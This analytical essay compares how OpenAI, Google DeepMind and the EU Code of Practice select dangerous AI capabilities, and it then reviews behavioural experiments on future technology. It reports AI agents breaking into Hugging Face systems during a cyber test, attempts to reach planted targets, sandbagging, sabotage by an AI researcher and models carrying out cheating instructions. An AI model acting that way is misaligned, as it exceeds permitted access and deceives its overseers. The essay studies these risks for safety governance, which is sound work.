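A trial like the one in biology takes weeks of work to test a single capability, so companies and regulators can't study every capability that might appear and have to choose a few. OpenAI has published criteria for choosing, Google DeepMind has published the assumptions behind its choices, and the European Union has named four risks in a code that companies can sign. All three cover cyberattacks, but they disagree about persuasion and about how well people must understand a risk before starting work on it.

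### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company handles capabilities that could cause severe harm. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A capability becomes a "Tracked Category" if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on a similar document from Meta.

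OpenAI hasn't published its judgment on every criterion for every capability. The last two columns of the table show how its stated reasoning applies to AI that improves AI, which it tracks, and to help with nuclear weapons, which it doesn't.

| Criterion | OpenAI's wording | AI self-improvement | Help with nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | "possible to identify a causal pathway for a severe harm in the capability area" | Yes: automated research could advance faster than people can oversee it | Partly: a model could supply expertise, but a builder would still need fissile material and special equipment |
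| Measurable | "capability evaluations that measure capabilities that closely track the potential for the severe harm" | Yes: testers can set research tasks and time the progress between models | No: the most important knowledge is classified, so a company can't test for it fully |
| Severe | "a plausible threat model within the capability area that would create severe harm" | Yes, if people lost control of the system | Yes |
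| Net new | The outcome "cannot currently be realized as described" with tools like those of 2021 | Yes: no earlier tool could do the research itself | Unclear: states have built such weapons without AI, but small groups have not |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | "immediately felt, or are inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate" | Possibly: progress might outrun any response | Yes |

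OpenAI considers a risk plausible if there is an identifiable way it could lead to harm. It sets no minimum probability, whereas some philosophers do when discussing whether a being that might be conscious deserves moral concern.

OpenAI's three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well.

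The Critical threshold for self-improvement describes a capability much like the automated AI researcher. A model reaches it if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months in a row, it can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, which is well short of this fivefold increase, although the two figures use different baselines.

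OpenAI puts capabilities that could cause severe harm but don't meet all five criteria into "Research Categories". The five categories in version 2 of the framework are acting alone over long periods, sandbagging, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI promises to study how each could cause harm and to develop tests for it. Some of these categories already affect decisions. For example, if a model seems to be sandbagging, OpenAI may assume a cautious upper estimate of what it could do.

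### What the measurability rule leaves out

There are good reasons to want a test for a capability before making a binding promise about it. Without a test, a company can't tell when a model crosses a threshold, so it can't act on that threshold. It could also declare every model safe, and outsiders couldn't check the claim.

People understand a new danger least when they have no test for it. Four of OpenAI's five Research Categories concern what a model might do by itself or against its overseers, while two of its three Tracked Categories mainly concern people misusing a model. OpenAI said its accounts of how long-range autonomy and self-replication would cause harm were not yet developed enough for it to track those capabilities. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, is especially difficult because it makes tests of every other capability less reliable.

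In July 2026, fifteen months after OpenAI sorted the categories this way, its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. The incident involved hacking, which OpenAI tracked, and unauthorised action, which it was still only researching.

OpenAI then built a test for this behaviour within weeks. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how engineers took the hardest tasks from the same cybersecurity evaluation and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This speed suggests that OpenAI could have measured at least part of the problem earlier. A capability may lack a test only because nobody has funded one, so each Research Category would be more useful with a deadline for producing a test.

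OpenAI has since suggested a way to take precautions without first choosing a capability. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company proposed on 30 November that the industry set thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. At the first threshold, developers would have to show that they could reliably monitor their models' behaviour. This rule could apply even if nobody had foreseen the particular danger. But perplexity doesn't show which abilities a model has, so developers would still need specific tests to know what to guard against.

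### Persuasion

Researchers can measure persuasion fairly easily, yet OpenAI stopped tracking it. The first version of its framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), included persuasion as a category. OpenAI would rate a model Critical if its content could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their own interests. In April 2025, OpenAI removed the category because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and because many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It still bans using its products for political campaigning and investigates influence operations.

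In the June 2026 preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

This evidence strengthens the case on two of the five criteria. It shows that researchers can measure the capability against skilled people, and it suggests that AI could give anyone more persuasive power than they could previously hire. It is much weaker evidence of severity, because persuading more people to donate to charity is very different from persuading almost anyone to act against their own interests. Uuk and colleagues also found only weak evidence linking persuasion to loss of control.

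OpenAI's definition makes severity especially hard to show because it measures harm in deaths and economic loss, which excludes some harms. If AI-written messages swung a national election, for example, the damage might be enormous without thousands of deaths or a calculable economic loss.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi rejects OpenAI's reasoning. He accepts that society must handle part of the problem, but argues that society could not cope with a model at the old Critical level even with advance warning. He says a company must track risks "long before they become problems", and suggests that OpenAI restore persuasion at least as a Research Category. This would be a reasonable compromise, since OpenAI created those categories for capabilities that fail some of the criteria, and the June preprint makes it harder to justify leaving persuasion out altogether.

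### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

Google DeepMind pays more attention to how a dangerous capability would arise. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's plan for preventing AGI from severely harming humanity. Its concrete example is a hypothetical system that matches or beats 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

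For most technologies, the usual approach is to release a product in stages, watch for problems and correct them, because rules made too early can do more harm than good. This approach fails if the first accident could be a catastrophe. During the Manhattan Project, scientists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, so they had to rule this out by theoretical analysis before the first test.

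Shah and colleagues work now on risks that require capabilities they can already foresee, and they defer work on other risks until there is more evidence. They use five assumptions to decide which capabilities they consider foreseeable.

| Assumption | Evidence they offer | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The current paradigm continues | More computing power, more data and better algorithms have driven past progress and can plausibly keep growing | Prefer safeguards that fit today's training methods |
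| There is no human ceiling | They see no fundamental barrier at the human level, and AlphaFold already understands proteins better than anyone | Use AI to help supervise AI |
| Timelines are uncertain | They are highly unsure of the date but find powerful AI by 2030 plausible | Develop safeguards that engineers could introduce quickly at any time |
| Progress may accelerate | Economic growth models allow automated research to produce better AI, which then does more research | Prepare to give AI more of the safety work |
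| Progress is approximately continuous | They draw on how often large jumps have happened before and on the record of AI so far | Test safeguards step by step and defer distant risks |

Shah and colleagues argue that progress under the current paradigm is unlikely to stall before 2030, because its main inputs can keep growing and should continue to bring improvements. They also argue that another approach is unlikely to replace it soon, because the current one has far more money and expertise behind it, its success discourages people from funding rivals, and no mature rival shows similar promise. Many researchers disagree with at least part of this, including the half of those in the Cybernews poll who thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

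Google DeepMind's plan would work much better if AI progress stalled than if the field switched to a different kind of AI. A stall would make some of the safety research unnecessary, while a switch would require the company to rethink its approach from the beginning.

The decision to defer risks depends most on Shah and colleagues' assumption that general capabilities won't jump suddenly while computing power and research effort increase gradually. This assumption still allows for fast progress in calendar time. Suppose a dangerous capability will appear after inputs grow tenfold. Researchers have a year to prepare if that growth takes a year, but only about ten weeks if it happens five times as fast. Progress could therefore be gradual relative to inputs and still leave too little time to prepare for a deferred risk. Shah and colleagues propose using AI to speed up safety research too, which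 will work only if AI helps safety research about as much as it helps the rest of the field.

They defer three main risks:

- **Goal drift.** While working on a problem, a model might form new concepts that change what it is trying to achieve.
- **Self-editing.** An AI system might rewrite its own weights instead of doing research as people do.
- **Superintelligence.** A system far beyond human ability might have dangerous capabilities that nobody has thought of.

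The automated researcher is not on this list, because Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI will speed up AI research by doing the same kinds of work as human researchers. Their plan therefore covers the danger that a misaligned system would sabotage that work. The paper's scope also excludes accidental mistakes, which ordinary safety engineering should reduce, and harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems. These exclusions do not depend on further evidence about capabilities.

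Shah and colleagues' reasons for deferring work on goal drift already need to be re-examined. In 2025 they considered it implausible partly because models were poor at learning new skills while running, and they cited the original ARC-AGI benchmark as a test of this weakness. GPT-6 Astra has since learned many of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, even with only its own notes to rely on. This doesn't show that goal drift is near, because learning the rules of a small game is much easier than forming concepts that would overturn a model's goals. But the ability has improved a great deal, and Shah and colleagues said that researchers should keep watching it.

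### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union gives companies less freedom to choose. Companies can sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories must assess four "systemic" risks, whatever their own criteria would select:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
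- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

OpenAI therefore has to consider persuasion under the Code, although it doesn't track persuasion under its own Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarises how it meets the Code and a similar law in California. This document counts a single incident as severe harm if a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, so many more possible incidents qualify under the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

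The law can require companies to assess a risk that they have no good way to measure. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory" and has no severity levels for it, though it has three for each of the other risks. It argues that monitoring after release works better against influence operations than testing beforehand. Its levels for loss of control are also exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

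The Code also requires signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names. They must follow a structured process and consider dangers to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must also use information from beyond their own model, such as research, past incidents and forecasts. A risk counts as systemic if it comes from the advanced capabilities of the most powerful models, could significantly affect the EU market and could spread widely.

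This requirement to look for other risks corrects a weakness of any fixed list, but the companies do the searching themselves. They have little reason to look hard, because each additional risk they find gives them more work. OpenAI's public summary lists only the four named risks.

The Code also requires some forecasting. For the named risks, a company must define capability levels, including at least one that its model has not reached, and estimate when its models will pass the highest level reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but the company must explain the assumptions behind it. Regulators can later compare these estimates with what happened, as researchers have done with expert forecasts.

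### A cyber threshold from anticipation to arrival

Cybersecurity is the clearest case of a company preparing for a capability and later observing it. OpenAI published the first version of its framework on 18 December 2023, "well before" models approached dangerous levels of capability, as it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). That version had four levels. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium", which had made no practical difference, and kept High and Critical.

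A model is rated High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for instance by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It is rated Critical if, without detailed human guidance, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them. It is also rated Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

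In February 2026, about 26 months after its first framework, OpenAI treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High for the first time. According to the system card, the classification was a precaution. On 7 August, after a few days of tests on Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. It confirmed the Critical classification on 1 September, only seven months after first treating a model as High, and began releasing Astra two days later.

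In the tests, Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that some of the answers had been in the model's training data, so it assembled 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it built a web page that could escape a browser's protections and run commands on the computer that opened it. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to gain full control of it.

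These results are impressive, but they cover fewer systems than the threshold's "many" might suggest, so the classification involved some judgement. Later work gave broader evidence for a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified as high severity. It also helped them build working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of Linux, 588 of which were previously unknown.

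OpenAI had therefore described the right capability in advance, and it applied the same wording sixteen months later. The classification led OpenAI to pause Astra work that didn't meet its new security rules, add monitoring and restrict access to the most advanced cyber abilities. The company had already stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI had prepared the safeguards much less well. Under the 2025 framework, it was to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But Astra already existed when OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI argues that the protections it added during the summer reduce the risk enough, but it designed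 many of them after it learned about the problem.

OpenAI has not published the rewritten framework. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices. OpenAI's list of safety announcements up to 9 November contains no new version of the Preparedness Framework, so version 2, from April 2025, still appears to be in force.

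*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review of version 2 from 2025, praised the framework's clearer structure but expressed moderate worry about its thresholds, especially for cybersecurity. It also objected that the framework was not much of a commitment because the sections on safeguards didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

Cybersecurity was probably one of the easier capabilities to anticipate. People already carry out cyberattacks, so OpenAI could describe a more capable attacker, and software can check whether an attack works. Manipulation has only the first advantage, since people already manipulate each other but software can't check whether it worked, and goal drift has neither.

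### Dark speculation

Criteria and thresholds help only with dangers that somebody has already thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter et al., 2025) proposes a way to find others and estimate their size. It argues that catastrophic AI risk is hard to analyse mainly because the list of possible catastrophes is incomplete, a problem made worse because people tend to expect only the kinds of disaster that have happened before.

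Their process has three steps. One group writes detailed scenarios of how AI might cause a catastrophe. Insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risk, then estimate how often each scenario would occur and how much damage it would do. Finally, decision-makers use the combined estimates to choose precautions. All the groups repeat the process as they learn more. The process is meant to improve judgement about extreme events, whether or not anyone sells insurance against them.

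The mathematical model treats catastrophes as sudden losses that arrive at random times. Each type of catastrophe has an average rate, and the size of each loss varies. Multiplying each type's rate by its average loss gives its expected loss per year, and adding these gives the total for all the scenarios.

In a hypothetical example, the writers begin with two cyberattack scenarios. The underwriters expect the first once in 50 years, with losses of $20 billion, and the second once in 200 years, with losses of $200 billion. In the next round, the writers add a scenario that nobody had considered, and the underwriters expect it once in 1,000 years.

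| Scenario | Rate per year | Average loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack shuts down a large payment network | 0.02 | $20 billion | $0.4 billion |
| An attack damages a national power grid | 0.005 | $200 billion | $1 billion |
| Automated attacks disable hospitals, banks and power in several countries at once | 0.001 | $3,000 billion | $3 billion |

If the scenarios are independent, the third raises the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years only from 22% to 23%, but it raises the expected loss from $1.4 billion to $4.4 billion a year. A government that had stopped after the first round would have missed more than two-thirds of the expected loss.

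Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers independent of the underwriters, because people who did both jobs might avoid scenarios that are hard to price. They also recommend analysing several types of risk in parallel, and writing scenarios in enough detail to show what causes the harm and what could prevent it. In the example, a detailed account of the third scenario might show that all the victims depend on the same software, which a government could then protect.

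The underwriters' estimates are the weakest part of the calculation. Insurers normally learn how often something happens from past claims, but there are no claims for an event that has never occurred. If the third scenario were ten times rarer, the expected total would fall from $4.4 billion to $1.7 billion, and nobody could show from experience which figure was right. Even so, researchers can use the calculation to find which estimate matters most and would benefit most from better evidence.

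Unlike OpenAI's criteria, this process doesn't require a test before a risk is added to the list. Underwriters could add a scenario for goal drift or mass manipulation with a rough estimate, then revise it as experiments produced results. A scenario that nobody writes still adds nothing to the total, so the total will be too low if the writers fail to imagine some of the risks.

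## How do behavioural scientists choose future technologies for experiments?

Behavioural scientists who want to know how people will react to a future technology have to imitate it well enough for someone today to use it. Rahwan and colleagues call this research "science fiction science". Their rules favour technologies that are nearly ready, have quick effects and change only part of life. AI companies choose which future capabilities to prepare for mainly by how much harm they could cause, and these rules exclude most of the dangers that companies worry about.

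In such an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a simulated technology, or to different rules for using it, and measure how they behave. To study automated lie detection, for example, they could give a detector to half the participants and count how often each group accuses a stranger of lying. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that a detector might make people less inhibited about accusing others.

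Behavioural scientists who study future technologies aim to predict their side effects rather than their invention. The science-fiction editor Frederik Pohl wrote that a good story should predict "not the automobile but the traffic jam". Futurists and ethicists already study such effects, mostly through expert discussion, scenarios and philosophical argument, but they seldom measure behaviour.

### Three ways to get the future wrong

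The results of an ordinary experiment are usually most accurate when it is run, and become less accurate as the world changes. An experiment on a future technology has no real behaviour to match until the technology arrives, so researchers hope its results will become more accurate with time. Rahwan and colleagues identify three reasons why they might not.

**People may misjudge how they would react to a future technology.** They are often wrong about how they will feel even in familiar situations. *The New Social Image* (2026), which showed participants videos of an AI-driven device in an office, acknowledges that they might not act as they said they would.

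A technology may turn out differently from how researchers imagined it. About twenty years ago, researchers asked the public how comfortable they would be with nanotechnology that enhanced the mind. Nanotechnology didn't develop in that direction, and Rahwan and colleagues accept that the questions had little predictive value. People's opinions of an imaginary product are a poor guide to how they would treat a real one.

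**Society may change.** The COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots, for example, so a survey from 2019 would have underestimated acceptance in 2021.

A more realistic simulation can reduce only the first problem. To limit the other two, researchers have to choose their subjects carefully.

### The selection rules

Rahwan and colleagues recommend technologies that have reached at least level 4 on the readiness scale, meaning that a small prototype works. The more developed a technology is, the more likely the simulation is to resemble the final product. This rule would probably have excluded mind-enhancing nanotechnology, but Rahwan and colleagues already knew how that case had ended, so it is not an independent test of the rule.

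They also recommend studying effects that appear soon after a technology is introduced, because experiments are short. For example, researchers can ask future parents which traits they would select in an embryo, but can't observe in an experiment whether, decades later, society would stigmatise people with the traits that parents had rejected.

Finally, the technology should have a moderate impact. The economist Mario Coccia's scale sorts past innovations into low, medium and high impact, with the internet, steam power and electricity in the high tier. Rahwan and colleagues prefer the lower two tiers, where they place text messaging, credit cards and in-vitro fertilisation. A participant can imagine paying by card in an otherwise familiar world, but someone asked to imagine living for several centuries would also have to picture different careers, families and governments, and each participant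 would picture them differently.

The impact rule is the hardest to apply because Coccia's scale classifies technologies whose effects are already known. For a new technology, researchers have to guess its tier before running the experiment meant to reveal its effects.

The readiness rule can also leave researchers little time to run experiments. Driverless cars took about 17 years to get from level 6 to a taxi service in San Francisco, which was long enough for many studies. AI software can become a product much faster, and a team that waits for a prototype may still be recruiting participants when the product goes on sale.

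### Five grades of simulation

Rahwan and colleagues rank methods of simulating the future by how closely they reproduce the experience.

| Grade | What participants do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Read a description and imagine the rest | A survey about the risks of nanotechnology |
| Pictures | Respond to a drawing or other visual aid | The Moral Machine's scenes of unavoidable crashes |
| Virtual or augmented reality | Act inside a computer-generated scene | A virtual driverless car facing a moral dilemma |
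| Physical simulation of one situation | Interact with real objects or machines | Taking orders from a robot boss |
| Full physical environment | Live in a purpose-built setting | The Mars Desert Research Station |

When researchers describe a future technology in little detail, participants fill in the gaps, sometimes from science fiction. A mock-up can cheaply supply some of the missing context. In one experiment, people used an app that supposedly offered recommendations from an AI master chocolatier. Sometimes researchers can only describe the technology in text, as with drugs that would improve the brain.

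Greater realism can have drawbacks. A Mars habitat costs far more than most researchers can afford, and a vivid simulation may encourage participants to behave as the experimenters expect.

The robot boss blinked and moved its neck automatically, but experimenters watching through cameras controlled its decisions and replies. Researchers call this the Wizard of Oz technique, after the man behind the curtain in the story. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) dates the term to around 1980.

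A recent example is *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026). Fourteen people explored a data dashboard while an "AI assistant" offered help they hadn't asked for. The assistant was a researcher who watched their shared screens, listened to them think aloud and sent messages through Zoom's chat, sometimes editing drafts written by GPT-4o. The purpose was to find out what people wanted from such an assistant, not to test whether its help was effective.

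The technique works only if participants believe the machine is real. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an experiment on how AI changes moral decisions, therefore notes that none of its 165 participants reported having been in a conformity or deception experiment before.

Thill (2026) argues in *Stop Pretending Social Robots Are Inevitable* that robot researchers have forgotten the hidden person's original purpose, which was to stand in for the hardest part of a system under development while engineers gradually replaced them with code. If nobody intends to write the code, the person can imitate abilities that no one knows how to build. The readiness rule offers some protection against this, provided researchers apply it to the imitated ability as well as to the robot's body.

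### Driverless cars

Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon base much of their case on their own research into driverless cars. In 2016, they published experiments in which people read about unavoidable crashes. Participants wanted cars to save as many lives as possible when they thought as citizens, but as consumers they preferred cars that put passengers first. The researchers also measured whether people would support government regulation of the choice and whether they would buy a regulated car.

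The Moral Machine varied several features of each crash at once, so researchers could use its 40 million decisions to estimate how much weight people gave to each feature and how this differed between cultures. But even with that many answers, they couldn't tell whether people would make the same choices outside a game. Later studies used virtual reality to make the dilemmas more realistic.

Self-driving cars then arrived as a taxi service, whereas the experiments had asked people about buying private cars, so sales data cannot yet show whether people would refuse to buy a car that might sacrifice them. Taxi passengers choose a ride but have no say in how the company programs the car.

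Rahwan and colleagues credit this research with informing policy recommendations and later legislation. Bonnefon was lead author of one set of these recommendations, so some of the influence came from the researchers' own policy work. Rahwan and colleagues admit that the method's effect on industry is hard to assess, because companies rarely explain how they use behavioural research. The case is good evidence that experiments can start a useful debate early, but not that participants' answers predicted anyone's behaviour.

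Their other main case is cooperation between people and machines. About a decade ago, researchers began testing whether people would cooperate with software agents in repeated games where each player could profit by betraying the other. People cooperated less with cooperative machines than with other people, because they considered it acceptable to exploit a machine. Conversational agents have since become common, so the kind of technology these researchers studied did arrive.

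### Recent experiments on AI

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when an AI does the cheating for them. In two of the 13 experiments, participants reported ten private die rolls and earned one cent for each point, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others gave instructions to a machine.

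About 95% of people who reported their own rolls were honest. That share fell to 75% among those who wrote explicit rules for the machine, 50% among those who chose examples for it to learn from, and 15% among those who set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The dial let people profit from a lie without having to state it explicitly. Any setting short of full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating, so the other 85% did not necessarily all demand the maximum profit. The main findings also held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of the honesty rates.

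The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Science Fiction Science* counts this research as a success for the method and says it foresaw a likely increase in tax fraud, though that increase is still only a prediction. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, as people usually do with today's agents, about a quarter said they had asked for cheating, while independent raters put the figure at 40%. There was no evidence that participants asked machines to cheat more than they asked people to. However, the AI models overwhelmingly carried out instructions to cheat fully, while about half of the human agents refused.

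Naito and Shirado's (2026) experiments in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* fit the method of "science fiction science" well, though the paper doesn't use that name. The researchers told participants that an AI had predicted whether they would take two boxes or only Box B. Box A contained $1. Box B contained $3 if the AI had predicted that they would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more.

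In the largest experiment, 42% to 45% of people left the extra dollar behind when they wrongly thought an AI had made a prediction, compared with 15% when they thought the contents were random. In another experiment, the system always "predicted" that people would take both boxes, but 31% still took only Box B in the fifth round.

Predictive AI is a good subject for an experiment because its effect on people is immediate and depends on what they believe about the AI, so researchers don't have to build a real predictor. The effect is not unique to AI, since people in imagined situations gave up the guaranteed benefit 27% of the time when an AI made the prediction and 37% of the time when a human expert did. A system with proven accuracy might have a stronger effect than one that people only assumed was accurate.

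The founders of the method have since applied it to the past. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people talk to either a current AI model or one trained only on text from before 1930. People tend to believe that earlier generations were more moral, so participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty. Ratings fell from 5.49 to 4.66 after talking to the pre-1930 model, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 after talking to the current one.

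The two models also differed in size, style and ability, and participants knew which kind they had, so Yakura and colleagues attribute the effect to the whole experience rather than to the 1930 cutoff alone. Simulations of future AI have the same problem. If a hidden person plays a brilliant AI adviser, participants may be responding to the adviser's manner or slow typing rather than to the quality of the advice.

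### Do experimenters know what to ask?

*science fiction science and artificial intelligence in our future* (Naked Capitalism, 2025), a response to the *Nature* article, argues that the method's biggest problem is that researchers generally don't know in advance which questions to ask. Its author worked next to a laboratory that developed genetically modified crops in the 1980s, and recalls that the scientists there never expected much of the public to object. An experiment could have measured objections only if someone had thought to look for them.

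Rahwan and colleagues suggest using questions from futurists, who imagine a desirable future and work backwards to find what could lead to it. They also recommend pre-mortems, in which people suppose that a project has failed and try to explain why. These methods draw on more people's ideas, though a whole group can still miss the same thing.

Thill makes a related criticism of research on social robots, a field that Rahwan and colleagues cite as an early example of their approach. Researchers often study how waiter robots should behave towards customers, but real waiter robots mostly carry food, and Thill compares them to washing machines. He proposes asking whether a study would still contribute anything if the imagined future never arrived. The experiment with the boxes would, because it shows how people reason about predictions, but the survey on mind-enhancing nanotechnology would contribute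 much less.

### What falls between experimenters and companies

OpenAI selects capabilities that could cause severe harm, while the experimenters exclude technologies that would transform society. Applying both sets of criteria to four possible effects of AI shows which effects each set includes.

| Possible effect | Suitable for a behavioural experiment? | Covered by OpenAI's framework? |
|---|---|---|
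| People cheat more when AI acts for them | Yes, the effect is immediate and easy to simulate | No, it falls short of severe harm |
| AI research accelerates beyond human control | No, it would change too much at once | Yes, under self-improvement |
| Supervisors miss sabotage by an AI researcher | Yes, a hidden person could play the AI | Partly, since undermining safeguards is a Research Category |
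| Doctors gradually lose skills that they leave to AI | No, the loss would take years | No, it would be slow and retraining could reverse it |

Both lists can therefore omit slow, widespread effects. *The missing discipline in AI* argues that AI systems can do well on technical measures and still harm people by shaping their habits and decisions. A company that tests only what a model can do would not notice this harm, and neither would an experimenter whose study lasts an hour.

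Even the example Rahwan and colleagues use to introduce their method falls partly in this gap. They suggest that early experiments on social media might have revealed that users compare themselves with more successful people or focus on moral outrage. These reactions can appear within minutes, but the effects on democracy developed over years as millions of people influenced one another. By the researchers' own rules, those effects would have been a poor subject for an experiment.

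Rahwan and colleagues suggest studying large social effects with computer simulations, in which many artificial people follow set rules and researchers observe the group. The results depend on those rules, but experiments can supply some of them, such as how often people share an outraged post. Researchers could also follow early users for several years, although the technology might be hard to change by the time they had an answer.

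### Dividing AI into narrow applications

Rahwan and colleagues expect AI to have a very strong or revolutionary impact, but they still recommend studying it in experiments by dividing it into narrower applications, such as driverless cars or systems that decide which patients to treat first. Researchers can simulate one of these, vary how it works and measure how people respond.

This is sensible advice for designing a single experiment, but the results of separate experiments may not show the effects of AI as a whole. Suppose an experiment finds that doctors who receive bad advice from an AI usually correct it after asking a colleague. If every colleague later relies on the same AI, that safeguard disappears. Separate experiments on individual doctors would not reveal this, but an experiment with whole teams might.

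Experimenters could use the same approach to study part of the automated AI researcher. Human scientists could secretly play the AI and send a supervisor results, some with deliberate errors. The experimenters could increase the number of results per day and measure how many errors the supervisor missed. If supervisors began to miss serious errors at twice the normal workload, a company would have a reason to limit the system's output or add more checks before deploying it. The experiment could not show what would happen to the company, its competitors or governments if AI research became several times faster.

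## Does studying AI that does not exist distract or mislead?

Some critics object to studying future technologies at all, however well researchers design individual experiments. They say it treats guesses as facts, relies on weak research, and takes money and attention away from harms that AI is already causing. They also point out that anyone can make a guess seem important by imagining a large enough disaster. The critics are right about many specific arguments, including some well-known ones about superintelligence. Their case is weaker against studying developments such as the automated AI researcher, which people can already test in part.

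### When "if" becomes "when"

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, describes a common kind of argument that begins with a technology that might be possible and ends with a demand for action now. Nordmann, a philosopher of science, was mainly criticising claims about nanotechnology and human enhancement, but two of his examples concern AI. One is a proposal, which he attributes to the futurologist Ian Pearson and others, to change criminal law so that courts can hold machines responsible. The reasoning goes like this:

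1. If machines come to act on their own decisions, the law will have to hold them responsible.
2. Machines are becoming more intelligent, so they may come to act in this way.
3. Legislators should therefore change the criminal code.

The third statement could be false even if the first two are true. To justify it, someone would have to show that such machines are likely and will arrive soon, and that legislators would gain by acting now instead of waiting. Nordmann calls skipping this justification a "foreshortening of the conditional", because the conclusion drops the "if".

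Nordmann's other AI example comes from Nick Bostrom, who wrote that assuming AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Bostrom concluded that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann replied that being unable to rule something out is no reason to take it seriously. He compared Bostrom's argument to that of creationists who demand equal treatment because biologists can't prove evolution absolutely.

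Nordmann's logic is sound, but his judgement about AI now looks poor. In 2007 he called human-level AI by 2050 "incredible", but 2050 is now close to the median date in several expert forecasts. He was also sceptical about brain–computer interfaces. In 2002, paralysed patients could use one to send a computer 2 bits of information a minute, and four years later they could send 40 bits, or about five letters. According to the draft minutes of a workshop, the devices might match natural speech by 2020 if they kept improving at this rate. Nordmann objected that spelling out words by concentrating is a different ability from communicating thoughts, so progress in one doesn't show a trend towards the other.

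In 2023, two American teams reported implants that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute. The faster rate is about half the speed of ordinary conversation. The extrapolation set the date too early, but it was a better guide to the speed of these devices than Nordmann's doubts. Nordmann was right that the two abilities differ, since the implants decoded brain signals for the movements of speech, not thoughts.

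Nordmann supports some planning for the future. He approves of the response to global warming, because people first asked whether the trend was real and would continue, and then looked for ways to slow it. He notes that nobody was calling for an ethics of life under water. He considers ethical concern a scarce resource and wants people to use it on questions they can connect to present evidence.

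Philosophers who defend speculation accept that attention is scarce, but they argue that a question about the future can deserve more of it than a question about the present if more is at stake, or if an early answer would do more good. Scientists also have to decide which research to pursue, and they can't do this well without discussing technologies that don't exist yet. If ethicists waited for each technology to arrive, they would have nothing to say while scientists were still choosing, which is the Collingridge dilemma again.

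This reply is a good reason to reject a general ban on speculation, but the argument about criminal law still needs evidence about when such machines might exist and a reason to change the law before they do. Hansson argues in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* that the value of a far-fetched case depends on the purpose of the discussion. In moral theory, it can test a principle that is supposed to hold even in extreme circumstances. In applied ethics, which should help people decide what to do, the same case can be harmful if it diverts them from urgent problems.

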